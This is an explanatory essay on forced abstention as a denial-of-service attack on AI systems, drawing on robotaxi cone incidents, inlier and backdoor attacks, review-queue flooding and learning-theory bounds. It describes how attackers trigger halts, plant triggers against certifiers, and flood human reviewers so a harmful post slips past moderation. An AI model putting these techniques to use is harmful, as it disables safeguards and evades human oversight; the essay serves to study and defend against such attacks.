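# Abstention on unfamiliar inputs as a denial-of-service vulnerability

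## What it means to stop on unfamiliar input, and how stopping can be attacked

Many AI systems have rules to give no answer, take no action, or pass the case to a person when they may handle it badly. Engineers add these rules because a wrong answer can do more harm than a late one. But an attacker who can supply inputs that trigger these rules can make the system stop without making it err. Evidence on how reliably attackers can do this, for how long, and with what resources is scattered across work on image classifiers, robots, language models and driverless taxis.

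In Denver in the autumn of 2026, a man in a Toyota Corolla repeatedly pulled in front of Waymo's driverless taxis and set orange traffic cones around them. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) explained that the cars stayed where they were because their software treats cones as marking no-go zones. The man also threw eggs at the cars, seven times in October alone, which cost the company roughly $2,000 in total. The district attorney's office saw no damage and brought no charges. The cars had not malfunctioned. To trap them, the man only had to know that a car should not drive through a coned-off patch of road.

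### Abstention, detectors and fallbacks

A system abstains when it chooses to give no answer or take no action on an input. An ordinary classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, maps each input to one of C labels. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) adds an extra output, ⊥, for when the classifier abstains. The abstention rate is the share of inputs that the classifier maps to ⊥.

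The argument for the extra output is old and generally sound. Without it, a classifier must pick a known category even for a digit too smudged for anyone to read. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, argue that "don't know" may then be the most reasonable answer, and that a designer who knows how harmful each kind of error and a rejection would be can work out when rejecting carries the least risk. A biometric lock, for example, refuses whenever the match is doubtful, because letting in a stranger is far worse than making an employee try again.

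Systems often abstain because an input is unfamiliar. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the data used to train or test the system. An OOD detector scores how unfamiliar an input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a set threshold. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines the detector as a function that returns 1 for an input from the training distribution and 0 for any other. Some detectors base their score on the classifier's confidence, on the theory that low confidence signals an unfamiliar input. Others measure how far the network's internal representation of the input lies from its representations of the training data.

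Wherever engineers set the threshold, the system will abstain on some ordinary inputs. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) examines detectors that accept 95% of ordinary inputs, so they reject one in twenty even when there is no attacker. Such an abstention is a false alarm if the system would have handled the input correctly.

After abstaining, a system needs a fallback, which may be to stop, switch to a simpler method or ask someone. A fallback that passes the decision to a human or a more capable system is an escalation. Miller and colleagues sketch an escalation for a self-driving vehicle that detects an attack on its image recognition, in which the vehicle slows down, pulls over, stops and waits for instructions.

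### Integrity against availability

Security engineers distinguish integrity, which means that a system's outputs are correct, from availability, which means that users get outputs when they need them. A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable to its proper users, without necessarily causing it to make errors. Delay can be enough, since the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *denial of service (DoS)* includes "the delaying of time-critical operations" in its definition. The entry adds that time-critical may mean milliseconds or hours, depending on the service. A two-second pause can therefore matter at a road junction but go unnoticed in a mail filter.

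Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, brought this split into the study of attacks on learning systems. Their taxonomy classifies attacks by whether the attacker influences training, whether the target is one particular case or a broad class, and whether the attack violates integrity or availability. Their running example is an intrusion detection system, which watches network traffic for hostile activity. An integrity attack gets an intrusion past the system undetected, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless.

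That definition counts classification errors, and an abstention is not quite one. *The security of machine learning*, a later version by the same group (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), comes closer. It describes availability attacks as ones that "cause denial of service, usually via false positives", meaning harmless inputs that the filter blocks. But its analysis uses only two classes and leaves out the third label, "unsure", that the spam filter SpamBayes gives to some messages. Neither this paper nor the current official taxonomy, from NIST (2025), has a separate category for the forced halt, an abstention that an attacker causes on purpose. The NIST taxonomy lists inputs that waste a model's time and energy, and tampering with training data or model parameters. For language models, it adds planted text that sends the model off on long tasks, stops it from using some of its tools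 or garbles its output.

Yet abstention deliberately gives up some availability for integrity, so an attacker can make a system lose more availability than its designer intended. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) shows this for its own monitor, which guards AI agents that schedule industrial maintenance. A predictive model uses sensor data to estimate how many operating cycles a machine has left. The monitor checks each estimate against the machine's own history, since remaining life cannot rise and can fall by at most one cycle for each cycle the machine runs. It sends implausible estimates to a human planner. On NASA turbofan-engine data, a stealthy attacker could fake an imminent failure on 52.9% of readings from healthy engines with a plain range check, compared with 4.6% with the monitor.

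The researchers then reversed the attacker's aim and optimized a small disturbance to the sensor readings that pushed the monitor's score over its threshold. The agent dispatched no wrong orders, but it did almost no work because it handed 96.1% of its decisions to people, compared with 8% on clean data.

The usual measures of robustness don't count forced abstention as a failure. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* counts a system as robust on an example if it classifies the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every slightly altered version. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) likewise counts an attacked input as an error only when the system answers and gets it wrong. Both penalise abstaining on clean inputs, so a system can't score well by always abstaining. But a system that answers every clean input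 correctly and abstains on every attacked one gets a perfect score on both measures, even though an attacker can halt it at will. For systems that can abstain, a high robustness score is therefore no evidence that they resist forced halts.

### Three triggers that are easy to confuse

Sometimes the input that triggers a halt really is unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues give the example of a mailbox in front of a system that recognizes only traffic signs. A detector that flags the mailbox is correct, so a more accurate detector will not prevent the halt. The attacker does not need access to the model's internals, only an object or a sentence that the model's makers did not anticipate.

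A small alteration can also make a familiar input look unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues call this an inlier attack. The attacker takes a picture of a stop sign, for example, and changes its pixels in small steps that push the classifier toward equal confidence in every category. A detector that relies on confidence then rejects the picture as unfamiliar, though a person still sees the same stop sign. (An outlier attack does the reverse, such as making a mailbox pass for a sign, and is an attack on integrity.) Ten steps were enough to defeat several standard detectors, with no pixel changing by more than 1/255 of its range. The attacker does need the model's parameters, and better training can make these false alarms rarer. Chen and colleagues propose training on altered examples of both kinds.

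An ordinary input can also stop a system by triggering a cautious rule. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported in July 2023 that robotaxis there treated traffic cones as sure signs of an emergency, so a cone placed on the hood stopped the car. If that account is right, the software recognised the cone, and a better OOD detector would not prevent the attack. The operator would have to loosen the rule, which could make the cars less safe around cones that mark real hazards, such as open trenches.

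Much of the evidence concerns altered inputs in the laboratory or cautious rules on the street, so it applies only partly to unfamiliar inputs. The consequences of a halt mostly carry over, since a stationary car blocks the lane and a review takes up a reviewer's time whatever caused the halt. Attack success rates do not carry over, because a disturbance that a researcher computes from a model's parameters may force halts far more often than an odd physical object does, or less often. Only tests with odd objects can settle which.

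### Attacks in training and attacks in use

The attacks described so far happen while the system is running, but an attacker may also act much earlier, by tampering with the training data or the model itself. Barreno and colleagues call these earlier attacks causative and those that leave training alone exploratory; NIST calls the two kinds training-time and deployment-time. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, used a causative attack against a classifier's certifier, a program that either proves that no small change to the input could alter the answer or reports that it cannot prove this. They planted a backdoor that lets a small mark on an image stop the certifier from producing a proof, which forces the system to abstain.

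Unlike the other kind of attack, planting a trigger that makes the system stop requires access to the supply chain or the training set. The trigger can be as small as a sticker on a road sign, and the system still passes its ordinary tests because the testers never show it the sticker. A successful attack with a planted trigger is weak evidence that an untampered system would stop on input that is merely unfamiliar.

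In 2010 Barreno and colleagues found that availability attacks on learning components at the time of use were "not common". They suspected that an attacker who could not influence training had better ways to cause denial of service. That was a reasonable guess for mail filters and network monitors, since flooding the server has the same effect. It applies less well to a driverless car, because a person in the street has no server to flood and the most accessible target is the rule that makes the car stop.

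### Whose request stops

Someone who feeds nonsense to a classifier and gets no answer has not denied service to anyone else. NIST's 2025 definition of an availability attack requires disruption of access for "other users or processes". Many forced halts in experiments are harmless in this sense, or would be if the experimenter were the only user.

Miller and colleagues judge whether a refusal does harm by asking where the input came from and who receives the decision. If the attacker picks an image from a private collection, alters it and alone receives the result, a correct answer would help no honest person, so refusing loses nothing. If the attacker intercepts an honest user's image on its way to the classifier, or alters a road sign that other people's cars must read, the refusal harms someone who needed the answer, which may be what the attacker wants. Barreno and colleagues, for example,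 imagine a merchant who gets a security filter to block the customers of a competitor's web shop.

A halt can affect other people even when the halted input is the attacker's own, because they may depend on the same road or the same human reviewers. The San Francisco activists behind the 2023 cone protests complained, in a video quoted by Fortune (2023), that robotaxis "block buses, emergency vehicles, and everyday traffic", and a car with a cone on its hood can do the same. Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store that scans submissions for malware and sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. An attacker can overload the reviewers by submitting apps that the scanner cannot clear, or by hiding the trigger in a code library that many developers use. Honest developers whose updates also need a review then have to wait. The scenario is hypothetical, but the same reasoning applies wherever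 one team handles escalations from many users.

### What "reliably stalled" would mean

A claim that attackers can reliably stall a system covers five things: how often attacks succeed, what resources each halt requires, how long it lasts, how many users it affects and how the system recovers. An experiment may measure one of these well without measuring the others.

The success rate is the share of attempts that end in an abstention, and it is hard to interpret without the abstention rate in normal use. The 96.1% in the ConfGuard experiment is striking because the same system escalated only 8% of clean decisions. Cost per halt can be measured for both the defender and the attacker. Arunkumar and colleagues put the defender's cost at $43 of planners' labour per decision under attack and $3.60 per decision on clean data. Both figures work out to about $45 for each decision that reaches a human.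 They do not estimate the attacker's cost, which includes getting access to the sensors, though an attack with a traffic cone costs almost nothing.

A halt can last anywhere from the milliseconds mentioned in NIST's glossary to however long help takes to arrive. A robotaxi with a cone on its hood stays frozen until someone removes the cone, according to Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023). Halts might also continue after an attack ends, though nobody has measured this. ConfGuard's monitor compares each new estimate with those it has already accepted, and it doesn't add rejected estimates to that history. If the machine's condition has really changed in the meantime, the monitor can keep rejecting good estimates because its reference is outdated. An attack can affect anyone from a single passenger to everyone whose cases go to the same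 reviewers.

Recovery depends on whether the system resumes by itself once the input is gone, and on whether the operator can recognise the attack and prevent a repeat. The defender's one advantage is that forced abstention is "loud", as Arunkumar and colleagues put it, because an escalation rate far above normal across a whole fleet is itself a sign of attack. They have not built an alarm based on that rate, nor have they tested a cap on escalations or a policy for a monitor that escalates nearly everything. Recognising the attack also helps only if the operator has a better response than continuing to stop. Switching the monitor off restores availability at once, but exposes the system to the wrong decisions the monitor was meant to catch. Barreno and colleagues asked in 2006 whether an attacker could degrade a detector until its administrators had to disable it.

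## What each halt costs, and how a queue of halted cases grows

Switching off a monitor that attackers keep triggering makes sense only if its abstentions do more harm than the errors it prevents. The harm from an abstention is easy to state for a single input, but harder when many halted cases need the same few people.

### The price at which abstaining pays

Chow, whose paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) is the classic treatment, reduced the choice to one comparison. Let a correct answer cost nothing, a wrong answer cost 1 and an abstention cost c. Suppose the most likely answer to an input has probability p of being right. Answering then costs 1 − p on average, while abstaining costs c whatever the truth is. The system should therefore abstain when 1 − p is greater than c, or in other words when

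p < 1 − c

With c = 0.2, the system should answer whenever it is more than 80% sure. It doesn't need a more precise estimate of its confidence. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%. With only two possible answers, abstaining is never worthwhile if c is above one half, because the more likely answer is right at least half the time.

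In practice, c is the cost of an abstention divided by the cost of an error. In the ConfGuard experiment, each decision that reached a human planner cost about $45. If a wrong maintenance order cost $1,000 (an invented figure), c would be 0.045, and the agent should escalate any decision with confidence below 95.5%. If a wrong order cost only $100, the cutoff would drop to 55%.

The rule also limits the damage an attacker can do. If a system follows it, its expected loss on any input, however strange, is at most c. This assumes that the system's probabilities are right and that c stays the same, and attackers can undermine both assumptions.

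### Why a threshold tuned on ordinary traffic fails

A real system only has an estimate of p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule doesn't give the best balance of errors and rejections when these estimates are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds can correct errors that engineers have measured on ordinary data, but an attacker looks for inputs where the estimate is worst. A confidence threshold can't distinguish the stop sign altered in an inlier attack from a picture that is really ambiguous.

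Unfamiliar inputs cause another problem. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for traffic that mixes ordinary inputs with outliers. The system should abstain when

(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p) + c_out × (P_out / P_in) > c_in

Here c_in is the penalty for abstaining on an ordinary input, and c_out is the penalty for answering an outlier. The ratio P_out / P_in measures how much more likely the input is among outliers than among ordinary inputs. If c_out is zero, the formula reduces to Chow's rule. Otherwise, the higher the ratio, the more confident the system must be before it answers, so no single confidence cutoff is right for every input.

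A fixed cutoff can be arbitrarily bad. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs gives each 50% when a picture looks equally like both, whether the chance that the picture shows an aeroplane is zero or 90%. The better rule avoids this, but it depends on what the outliers look like. Designers have to estimate that in advance, and an attacker can then choose the outliers.

Many designers fix the error rate they will accept among answered inputs, or the share of inputs the system must answer, instead of setting a penalty for abstaining. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best policy in both cases has the same form as in Chow's version, a cutoff on the expected error. In Chow's version the cutoff equals the abstention penalty c, but in the other two it depends on the mix of inputs. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention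 Rate* (2019) recommends capping abstentions where the bottleneck is how fast someone can process them, as it is for most review teams.

Suppose a designer picks a cutoff that sends 5% of ordinary inputs to review, and an attacker then supplies a tenth of all traffic, all of it below the cutoff. The share of inputs sent to review rises to 14.5%, which reduces availability. If the system instead moves the cutoff to cap reviews at 5% of traffic, the attacker's inputs use up the whole allowance because they look the most doubtful. Integrity then suffers, because the system must answer every honest case itself, including those it should have sent to review.

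The usual measures of robustness in effect apply no penalty for abstaining on altered inputs. Under Chow's rule, a classifier that faces no penalty should abstain unless it is certain of the answer. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) tested a method called CCAT on handwritten digits. It rejected only 1.82% of clean images and scored 75.5% on one of the usual robustness measures. Yet for 99.3% of the test images, it rejected some version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

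They propose a rejection penalty that shrinks as the alteration grows and can reach zero at the largest change the test allows. This penalises a classifier for halting over invisible noise, but gives little or no penalty for halting over a large sticker, even though the car stops in both cases.

### What a higher abstention rate does to the average

Lorenz and colleagues give two formulas for a system that runs its model first and uses a fallback when the model abstains. With a as the abstention rate,

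total utility = (1 − a) × model utility + a × fallback utility

total cost = model cost + a × fallback cost

Utility measures how well the system does its task, for example as the share of correct answers. The model's cost appears in full because the system runs the model on every input before answering or abstaining.

The first formula fits a fallback that always answers but less well, such as a simpler model or hand-written rules. The second fits a fallback that uses more resources, such as a slower certifier or a person. A model may need a few milliseconds for a prediction, and a person at least some seconds. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that the person takes roughly 1,000 times as long, and wages are an added cost.

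In an invented example, a model has a utility of 0.98, a crude backup has a utility of 0.70, and a human review costs 1,000 times as much as running the model.

| Abstention rate | Utility with the crude backup | Cost per input with human review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.974 | 21 |
| 0.10 | 0.952 | 101 |
| 0.30 | 0.896 | 301 |
| 0.60 | 0.812 | 601 |

Raising the abstention rate *a* from 0.02 to 0.60 cuts utility by a sixth but multiplies the cost by almost 29. A crude backup therefore handles forced halts at far lower cost than people do, if the application can tolerate its mistakes. People may well be more accurate than the model, in which case utility rises with *a* and all the damage is in cost and delay.

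An abstention rate of 0.60 is hard to reach for an attacker who can only submit their own inputs. The system abstains on 2 of 100 honest inputs. To raise the rate to 60%, the attacker must add 145 inputs and make the system abstain on every one, for a total of 147 abstentions in 245 inputs. The defender's total cost then rises about seventyfold, from 2,100 units to 147,245, so the average cost per input understates the harm. Every successful attack input adds 1,001 units, even if the overall abstention rate barely changes.

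An attacker who can alter other people's inputs, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign, does not need to outnumber them. The backdoor experiments by Lorenz and colleagues test one such attack. The formulas treat a as an input, so we can use them to calculate the effect of an abstention rate of 0.60, but they are not evidence that anyone can cause it.

### When cases arrive faster than people can clear them

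The cost formula also assumes that the fallback is available whenever the system needs it. Human reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases at a time, and the rest have to wait.

For example, ten reviewers who each clear one case a minute can together handle 10 a minute. Normally 6 cases arrive each minute, but an attacker adds 6 more. InfoQ's *The Mathematics of Backlogs*, a guide for software engineers, gives formulas for how fast a backlog grows and how long it takes to clear. The backlog grows at the rate of arrivals minus capacity, here 12 − 10 = 2 cases a minute. After an hour, 120 cases are waiting, and a new case waits 12 minutes. When the attack stops, the team has spare capacity for 4 cases a minute, so clearing the backlog takes another 30 minutes.

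Over those 90 minutes, 540 honest cases arrive and wait an average of six minutes each, for a total delay of 54 hours. The attacker's 360 cases took up only six hours of the reviewers' time.

The result depends heavily on how busy the team was before the attack. In the next table, the ten reviewers and the one-hour attack stay the same, and only the normal traffic changes.

| Normal cases a minute | Spare capacity a minute | Backlog after an hour | Longest wait | Time to clear afterwards |
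|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 120 | 12 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 8 | 2 | 240 | 24 minutes | 2 hours |
| 9 | 1 | 300 | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| 10 | 0 | 360 | 36 minutes | never |

Spare capacity slows the growth of the backlog during the attack and sets the speed of recovery afterwards. It matters more than the percentage of time that reviewers are busy. A team of 100 reviewers that receives 60 cases a minute is as busy as the team of ten that receives 6, but it can clear 40 extra cases a minute, so the same attack would have little effect on it.

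Cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others, so waits lengthen before the team reaches its limit. The sums above ignore this variation, and so imply that an attacker who adds fewer than 4 cases a minute does no harm. Call centres estimate the effect with the Erlang C formula, which gives the chance that a caller finds every operator busy. For the ten reviewers, it implies an average wait of about 1.5 seconds at 6 cases a minute. Adding 3 attack cases a minute raises the wait to 40 seconds, and adding 3.9 eventually raises it to almost ten minutes.

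An attacker can also lengthen the queue without sending more cases. For a single server, Harchol-Balter and Scully, in *The most common queueing theory questions asked by computer systems practitioners*, give Kingman's approximation:

average delay ≈ ρ / (1 − ρ) × (C_S² + C_A²) / 2 × average service time

Here ρ is the share of time the server is busy, and C_S² and C_A² measure how much the service times and the gaps between arrivals vary. If C_A² is 1 and C_S² rises from 1 to 10, the delay becomes 5.5 times as long at the same load. Cases that are slow to judge raise C_S² and also use up capacity. If each attack case took two minutes to review, two attack cases a minute would occupy all the spare reviewers.

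If the attacker's 360 cases all arrive in the first minute, the disruption still lasts about 90 minutes, but the longest wait rises from 12 minutes to about 36 and the average honest case waits three times as long. Some support systems create such bursts by design. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied a scheme in which a driverless car that predicts trouble sends simulated versions of the next moments to many remote operators at once. Larger batches make the car safer because they cover more possibilities, but they also allow one car stopped on purpose to occupy a whole group of operators.

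The queue may keep growing after the attack ends, because people who get no answer tend to try again. InfoQ describes an order-processing system whose payment service failed for eight minutes. Repeated requests raised the arrival rate to 2.5 times its normal level, and the queue kept growing for another 40 minutes after the service recovered. The ten reviewers have less spare capacity. If two in three honest users resubmit their cases, arrivals rise from 6 cases a minute to 10, and the backlog never shrinks.

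By this arithmetic, the attacker has to sustain more than 4 forced halts a minute. Whether any attacker can do so depends on the detector and the attacker's access to it, which are outside the scope of queueing theory.

### The shared fallback as the scarce resource

In each of these examples, the attacker uses up the reviewers' time while the model keeps running normally. That time is scarce even without an attack. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's report of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. At one post a minute, a full-time reviewer gets through about 10,000 a month. A filter that abstained on more than 0.25% of posts would send the reviewers more than they could handle.

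Chow's rule can let the rejection cost c vary by input, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as c(x). In a shared queue, however, c also depends on what everyone else has sent. When the ten reviewers have time to spare, one more case delays almost nobody. At the end of the attack, one more case takes up a tenth of a minute of the team's time. Each of the 180 honest cases that arrive before the queue empties then waits that much longer, which adds up to 18 minutes of delay.

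Lykouris and Weng build this into their rule for sending posts to review. They estimate the expected harm of leaving a post to the AI for as long as people will see it. The system sends the post to a reviewer only if that weighted harm exceeds the congestion, which they measure by the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations, the rule did much better than rules that ignored the queue.

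As an attack lengthens the queue, c rises and the cutoff 1 − c falls, so the system answers more of the doubtful cases itself. This is the right response to congestion, but it leads to more errors. An attacker who wants to get a harmful post through could flood the reviewers first and submit the post afterwards.

Sharing reviewers is efficient in normal times. Harchol-Balter and Scully show that merging separate queues into one, served by the same total staff, cuts delays sharply, because all the staff are rarely busy at once. But in a merged queue, an attack on one user can delay everyone. Amazon's *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs* describes how its engineers instead limit how much work each customer can submit and move the excess into a separate queue. Without such limits, a 30-minute surge from one customer at ten times the system's capacity could take 300 minutes to clear.

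Per-customer limits work when the attacker has to submit the cases, but they fail when honest users' inputs trigger the halts, because no single account stands out. This happens, for example, when every passing car reads the same sticker.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI output, proves that extra review capacity only postpones overload if the load compounds while capacity grows linearly. If the 6 cases a minute grow by 5% each month, they reach the team's limit of 10 after ten and a half months. Doubling the team delays the overload by another 14 months, and doubling it again adds only 14 more. The paper recommends limiting how much work reaches the reviewers. It is about ordinary growth, but an attacker who automates submissions could produce the same growth much faster.

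### When a halted machine sends no further requests

Cases kept reaching the ten reviewers however long the queue became. Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter (2006), in *Open Versus Closed*, call this an open system. In a closed system, a new request comes only after an earlier one has finished. A fleet of robots or driverless cars is close to closed, since a machine waiting for help doesn't send another request.

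Suppose the same ten reviewers serve 300 machines, and each machine requests help about once in 50 minutes of running. That is roughly 6 requests a minute, as before. An attacker then doubles the rate to one request every 25 minutes. If all 300 machines kept running, they would send 12 requests a minute, which is more than the reviewers can clear. But halted machines send no requests, so the backlog stops growing when 50 machines are halted. The other 250 send 10 requests a minute, exactly what the reviewers can clear, and each halt lasts about five minutes.

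So the queue stops growing, but every case in it is now a machine out of service. If the attacker could halt each machine after every five minutes of running, only 50 machines would be working at any moment, and each halt would last 25 minutes. The share of the fleet that has stopped is the useful measure in a closed system, because the length of the queue can look stable while most of the machines stand idle. A stopped car may also block other cars, which then need help too, so requests arrive faster again.

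The size of the fleet only weakly limits the queue if every vehicle stops at once. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, considers a future in which all American driving is automated. If each car needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours of driving, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support the whole country. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any moment. Even if all 19,072 operators were on duty and free, they would need almost 40 minutes to give each of those cars five minutes of help. Goodall is concerned with governments that might ground vehicles using false map entries or traffic cones, but anyone else who did this would create the same queue.

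Operators can make an open system behave more like a closed one by capping the number of unresolved cases per account. With a cap of one, an attacker with 20 accounts could hold at most 20 places in the queue, which would make everyone else wait two minutes.

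## Theorems on how often a learner can be made to say "I don't know"

An attacker who wants to keep reviewers overloaded has to keep forcing the system to halt. This may get harder if the system learns from each halt, because an input that a reviewer has explained should no longer be unfamiliar. Learning theorists have worked out how often an adversary can make a learning program abstain before running out of unfamiliar inputs. Some of their theorems limit the total number of abstentions. Others limit only the number on ordinary inputs, so an attacker can force as many halts as they have inputs for.

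### A learner that may never guess

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) defined the strictest of these models in *Knows What It Knows*, and it is usually called KWIK after the paper's title. The learner starts with a set H of hypotheses, each a rule that gives an answer to every input. An adversary chooses one hypothesis to be true and then presents inputs one at a time. The learner either answers or says "I don't know", in which case it is then shown the right answer. A single wrong answer counts as failure, though the full definition allows a small margin of error and a small chance of failure. The aim is a limit on the number of "I don't know" replies that holds whatever inputs the adversary picks.

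If H is finite and the answers contain no noise, a learner can avoid wrong answers while saying "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. To prove this, let the learner keep a list of the hypotheses that fit every answer seen so far, starting with all of them. If every hypothesis on the list gives the same answer to a new input, the learner gives that answer, which must be right because the true hypothesis is on the list. If they disagree, the learner says "I don't know", sees the right answer, and removes every hypothesis that gave a different one. Each "I don't know" therefore removes at least one hypothesis. The true hypothesis is never removed, so this can happen at most |H| − 1 times.

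This limit depends on what the learner knows about the form of the rule. Li and colleagues imagine a bar owner who wants to predict fights. One patron starts a fight whenever he is in the bar, unless another patron, a peacemaker, is there too. With 20 patrons there are more than a million possible groups, and a learner that memorised the outcome for each group might say "I don't know" once per group. A learner that knows there is one troublemaker and one peacemaker has only 20 × 19 = 380 hypotheses to consider, so it says "I don't know" at most 379 times.

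An adversary can sometimes force every halt that the limit allows. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs and 1,000 hypotheses, each of which predicts "yes" for a different input and "no" for all the others. The adversary leaves the input whose true answer is "yes" until last. At the first input, one hypothesis predicts "yes" and 999 predict "no", so the learner has to halt. The right answer is "no", which removes only one hypothesis. The same happens at every input up to the 999th. Only one hypothesis is then left, so the learner never halts again. At six forced halts a minute, the attack rate in the example of the ten reviewers, the adversary would use up all 999 halts in under three hours.

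A learner that may guess does far better. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, point out that it can say "no" until it is wrong. It errs at most once, because that mistake reveals the one "yes" input.

In the worst case, the learner that never guesses halts 999 times to avoid one mistake. By Chow's comparison of costs, this is worthwhile only if the mistake would cost more than 999 halts. Each decision that reached a human in the ConfGuard experiment cost about $45, so at that rate the mistake would have to cost about $45,000. A vehicle crash can easily cost that much, but a misfiled email would not. Even if the 1,000 inputs arrived in random order instead of one chosen by the attacker, the learner would still halt about 500 times on average.

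The gap is even wider for some kinds of rule, such as those where the answer is "yes" only when all the features in a certain set are present. Li and colleagues note that with n features, a learner that guesses makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that never guesses may need to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million "I don't know" answers.

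### Trading a few mistakes for far fewer halts

Designers can also let the learner make a few mistakes so that it says "I don't know" less often. Sayedi and colleagues asked how few "I don't know" answers a learner needs if it may make up to k mistakes. With one mistake allowed, the learner counts how many hypotheses on its list predict "yes" and how many predict "no". If the smaller group has fewer than √|H| members, the learner gives the larger group's answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know".

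Before the first mistake, every halt removes at least √|H| hypotheses, so there can be at most √|H| halts. A mistake leaves fewer than √|H| hypotheses on the list. From then on the learner stops guessing, and it halts at most √|H| more times. The total is at most 2√|H|, or about 63 halts for 1,000 hypotheses. Adjusting the cutoff as the list shrinks brings the limit down to about √(2|H|), or 45 halts. With k mistakes allowed, the general limit is

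(k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k + 1))

For any set of 1,000 hypotheses, these results give the following limits.

| Mistakes allowed | Most halts an adversary can force |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | 45 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 9 | 0 |

The last row describes a learner that always follows the majority. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining hypotheses, so only one is left after nine mistakes.

The problem is mathematically the same as the well-known puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you have to go up floor by floor, but with two you can skip floors until the first egg breaks. Likewise, allowing the learner one mistake reduces the number of halts by about 950, while allowing a second reduces it by only 15 more.

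Allowing a mistake is risky because the adversary who picks the inputs also picks where the mistake happens. In the example of 1,000 hypotheses, the learner that guesses "no" is wrong on the one input whose answer is "yes". If "yes" means that a machine must stop, that mistake may cause the accident the designers built the abstention rule to prevent.

### Guarantees for learners that train before the attack

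A KWIK learner faces hostile inputs from the start, but most deployed systems train on ordinary data before anyone attacks them. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) studied this case in *Beyond Perturbations*. The learner trains on n labelled inputs from ordinary traffic, then receives a batch of n unlabelled test inputs. An adversary who knows everything about the trained classifier may have replaced any number of these test inputs with anything. The learner decides which test inputs to reject and classifies the rest.

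The learner decides which inputs to reject by looking for rival classifiers that agree with its own on the training data but disagree with it on many test inputs. It rejects the inputs on which they disagree and repeats the search until no such rivals are left. The learner needs to see the whole batch because an adversary who finds a single error can submit the same input thousands of times, and a dense cluster of copies is suspicious even when one copy may look normal.

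The guarantee depends on the VC dimension d of the set of hypotheses, a standard measure of its complexity. This is the largest number of inputs to which the hypotheses can give every possible combination of answers. (The set of 1,000 hypotheses has a VC dimension of only 1, because no hypothesis says "yes" to two inputs.) With probability at least 1 − δ, two shares are both at most

√((2d log 2n + log 1/δ) / n)

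The two quantities are the share of test inputs that the learner gets wrong and the share of ordinary inputs that it rejects. With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 1%, the limit is about 6%.

No such limit applies to rejections of the adversary's inputs, which Goldwasser and colleagues say "cannot be bound absolutely". The learner may reject all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call a rejection false only if nobody altered the input. By that definition, refusing to read a stop sign with a sticker on it is not a false rejection, even though an honest passenger's car needed the answer. The limit on false rejections is an average over all ordinary inputs, so one small group of users could suffer most of them.

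Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a fixed price α on every abstention, including those on altered inputs, and a price of 1 on an error. They warn that the KWIK rule of abstaining whenever the data leave the answer open can reject every test input even without an attack. Their learner instead chooses the abstentions that minimise its loss under the worst hypothesis that still fits the training data. Its average loss is at most

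α × (share of test inputs altered) + (2d log 2n + log 1/δ) / n

With the same numbers as before, the second term is about 0.36%. If α is 0.1 and an attacker alters 1,000 of the 100,000 inputs, the learner abstains on at most about 4,600 inputs. The attack adds 1,000 to this limit, and the other 3,600 would be included even without an attack. So each altered input raises the limit by at most one abstention.

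That restricts an attacker who has to submit every input, but it hardly restricts one who puts up a sticker that alters the input of every passing car. The fixed penalty for each abstention is also a weakness, because each halt does more harm as a shared queue grows.

*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks on a network's internal representation of an input, which is a long list of numbers. The attacker can shift this representation any distance, but only in a random direction. The paper proves that for any classifier that must always answer, there is at least one category where the attacker succeeds almost half the time on nearly every example.

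A simple classifier that can abstain resists this attack. It finds the nearest training example and copies its label if the distance is below a threshold, and otherwise abstains. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack made an ordinary linear classifier err on 100% of images. Under the same attack, one version of the abstaining classifier erred on 4.8% of images. That version abstained on 3.3% of unaltered images.

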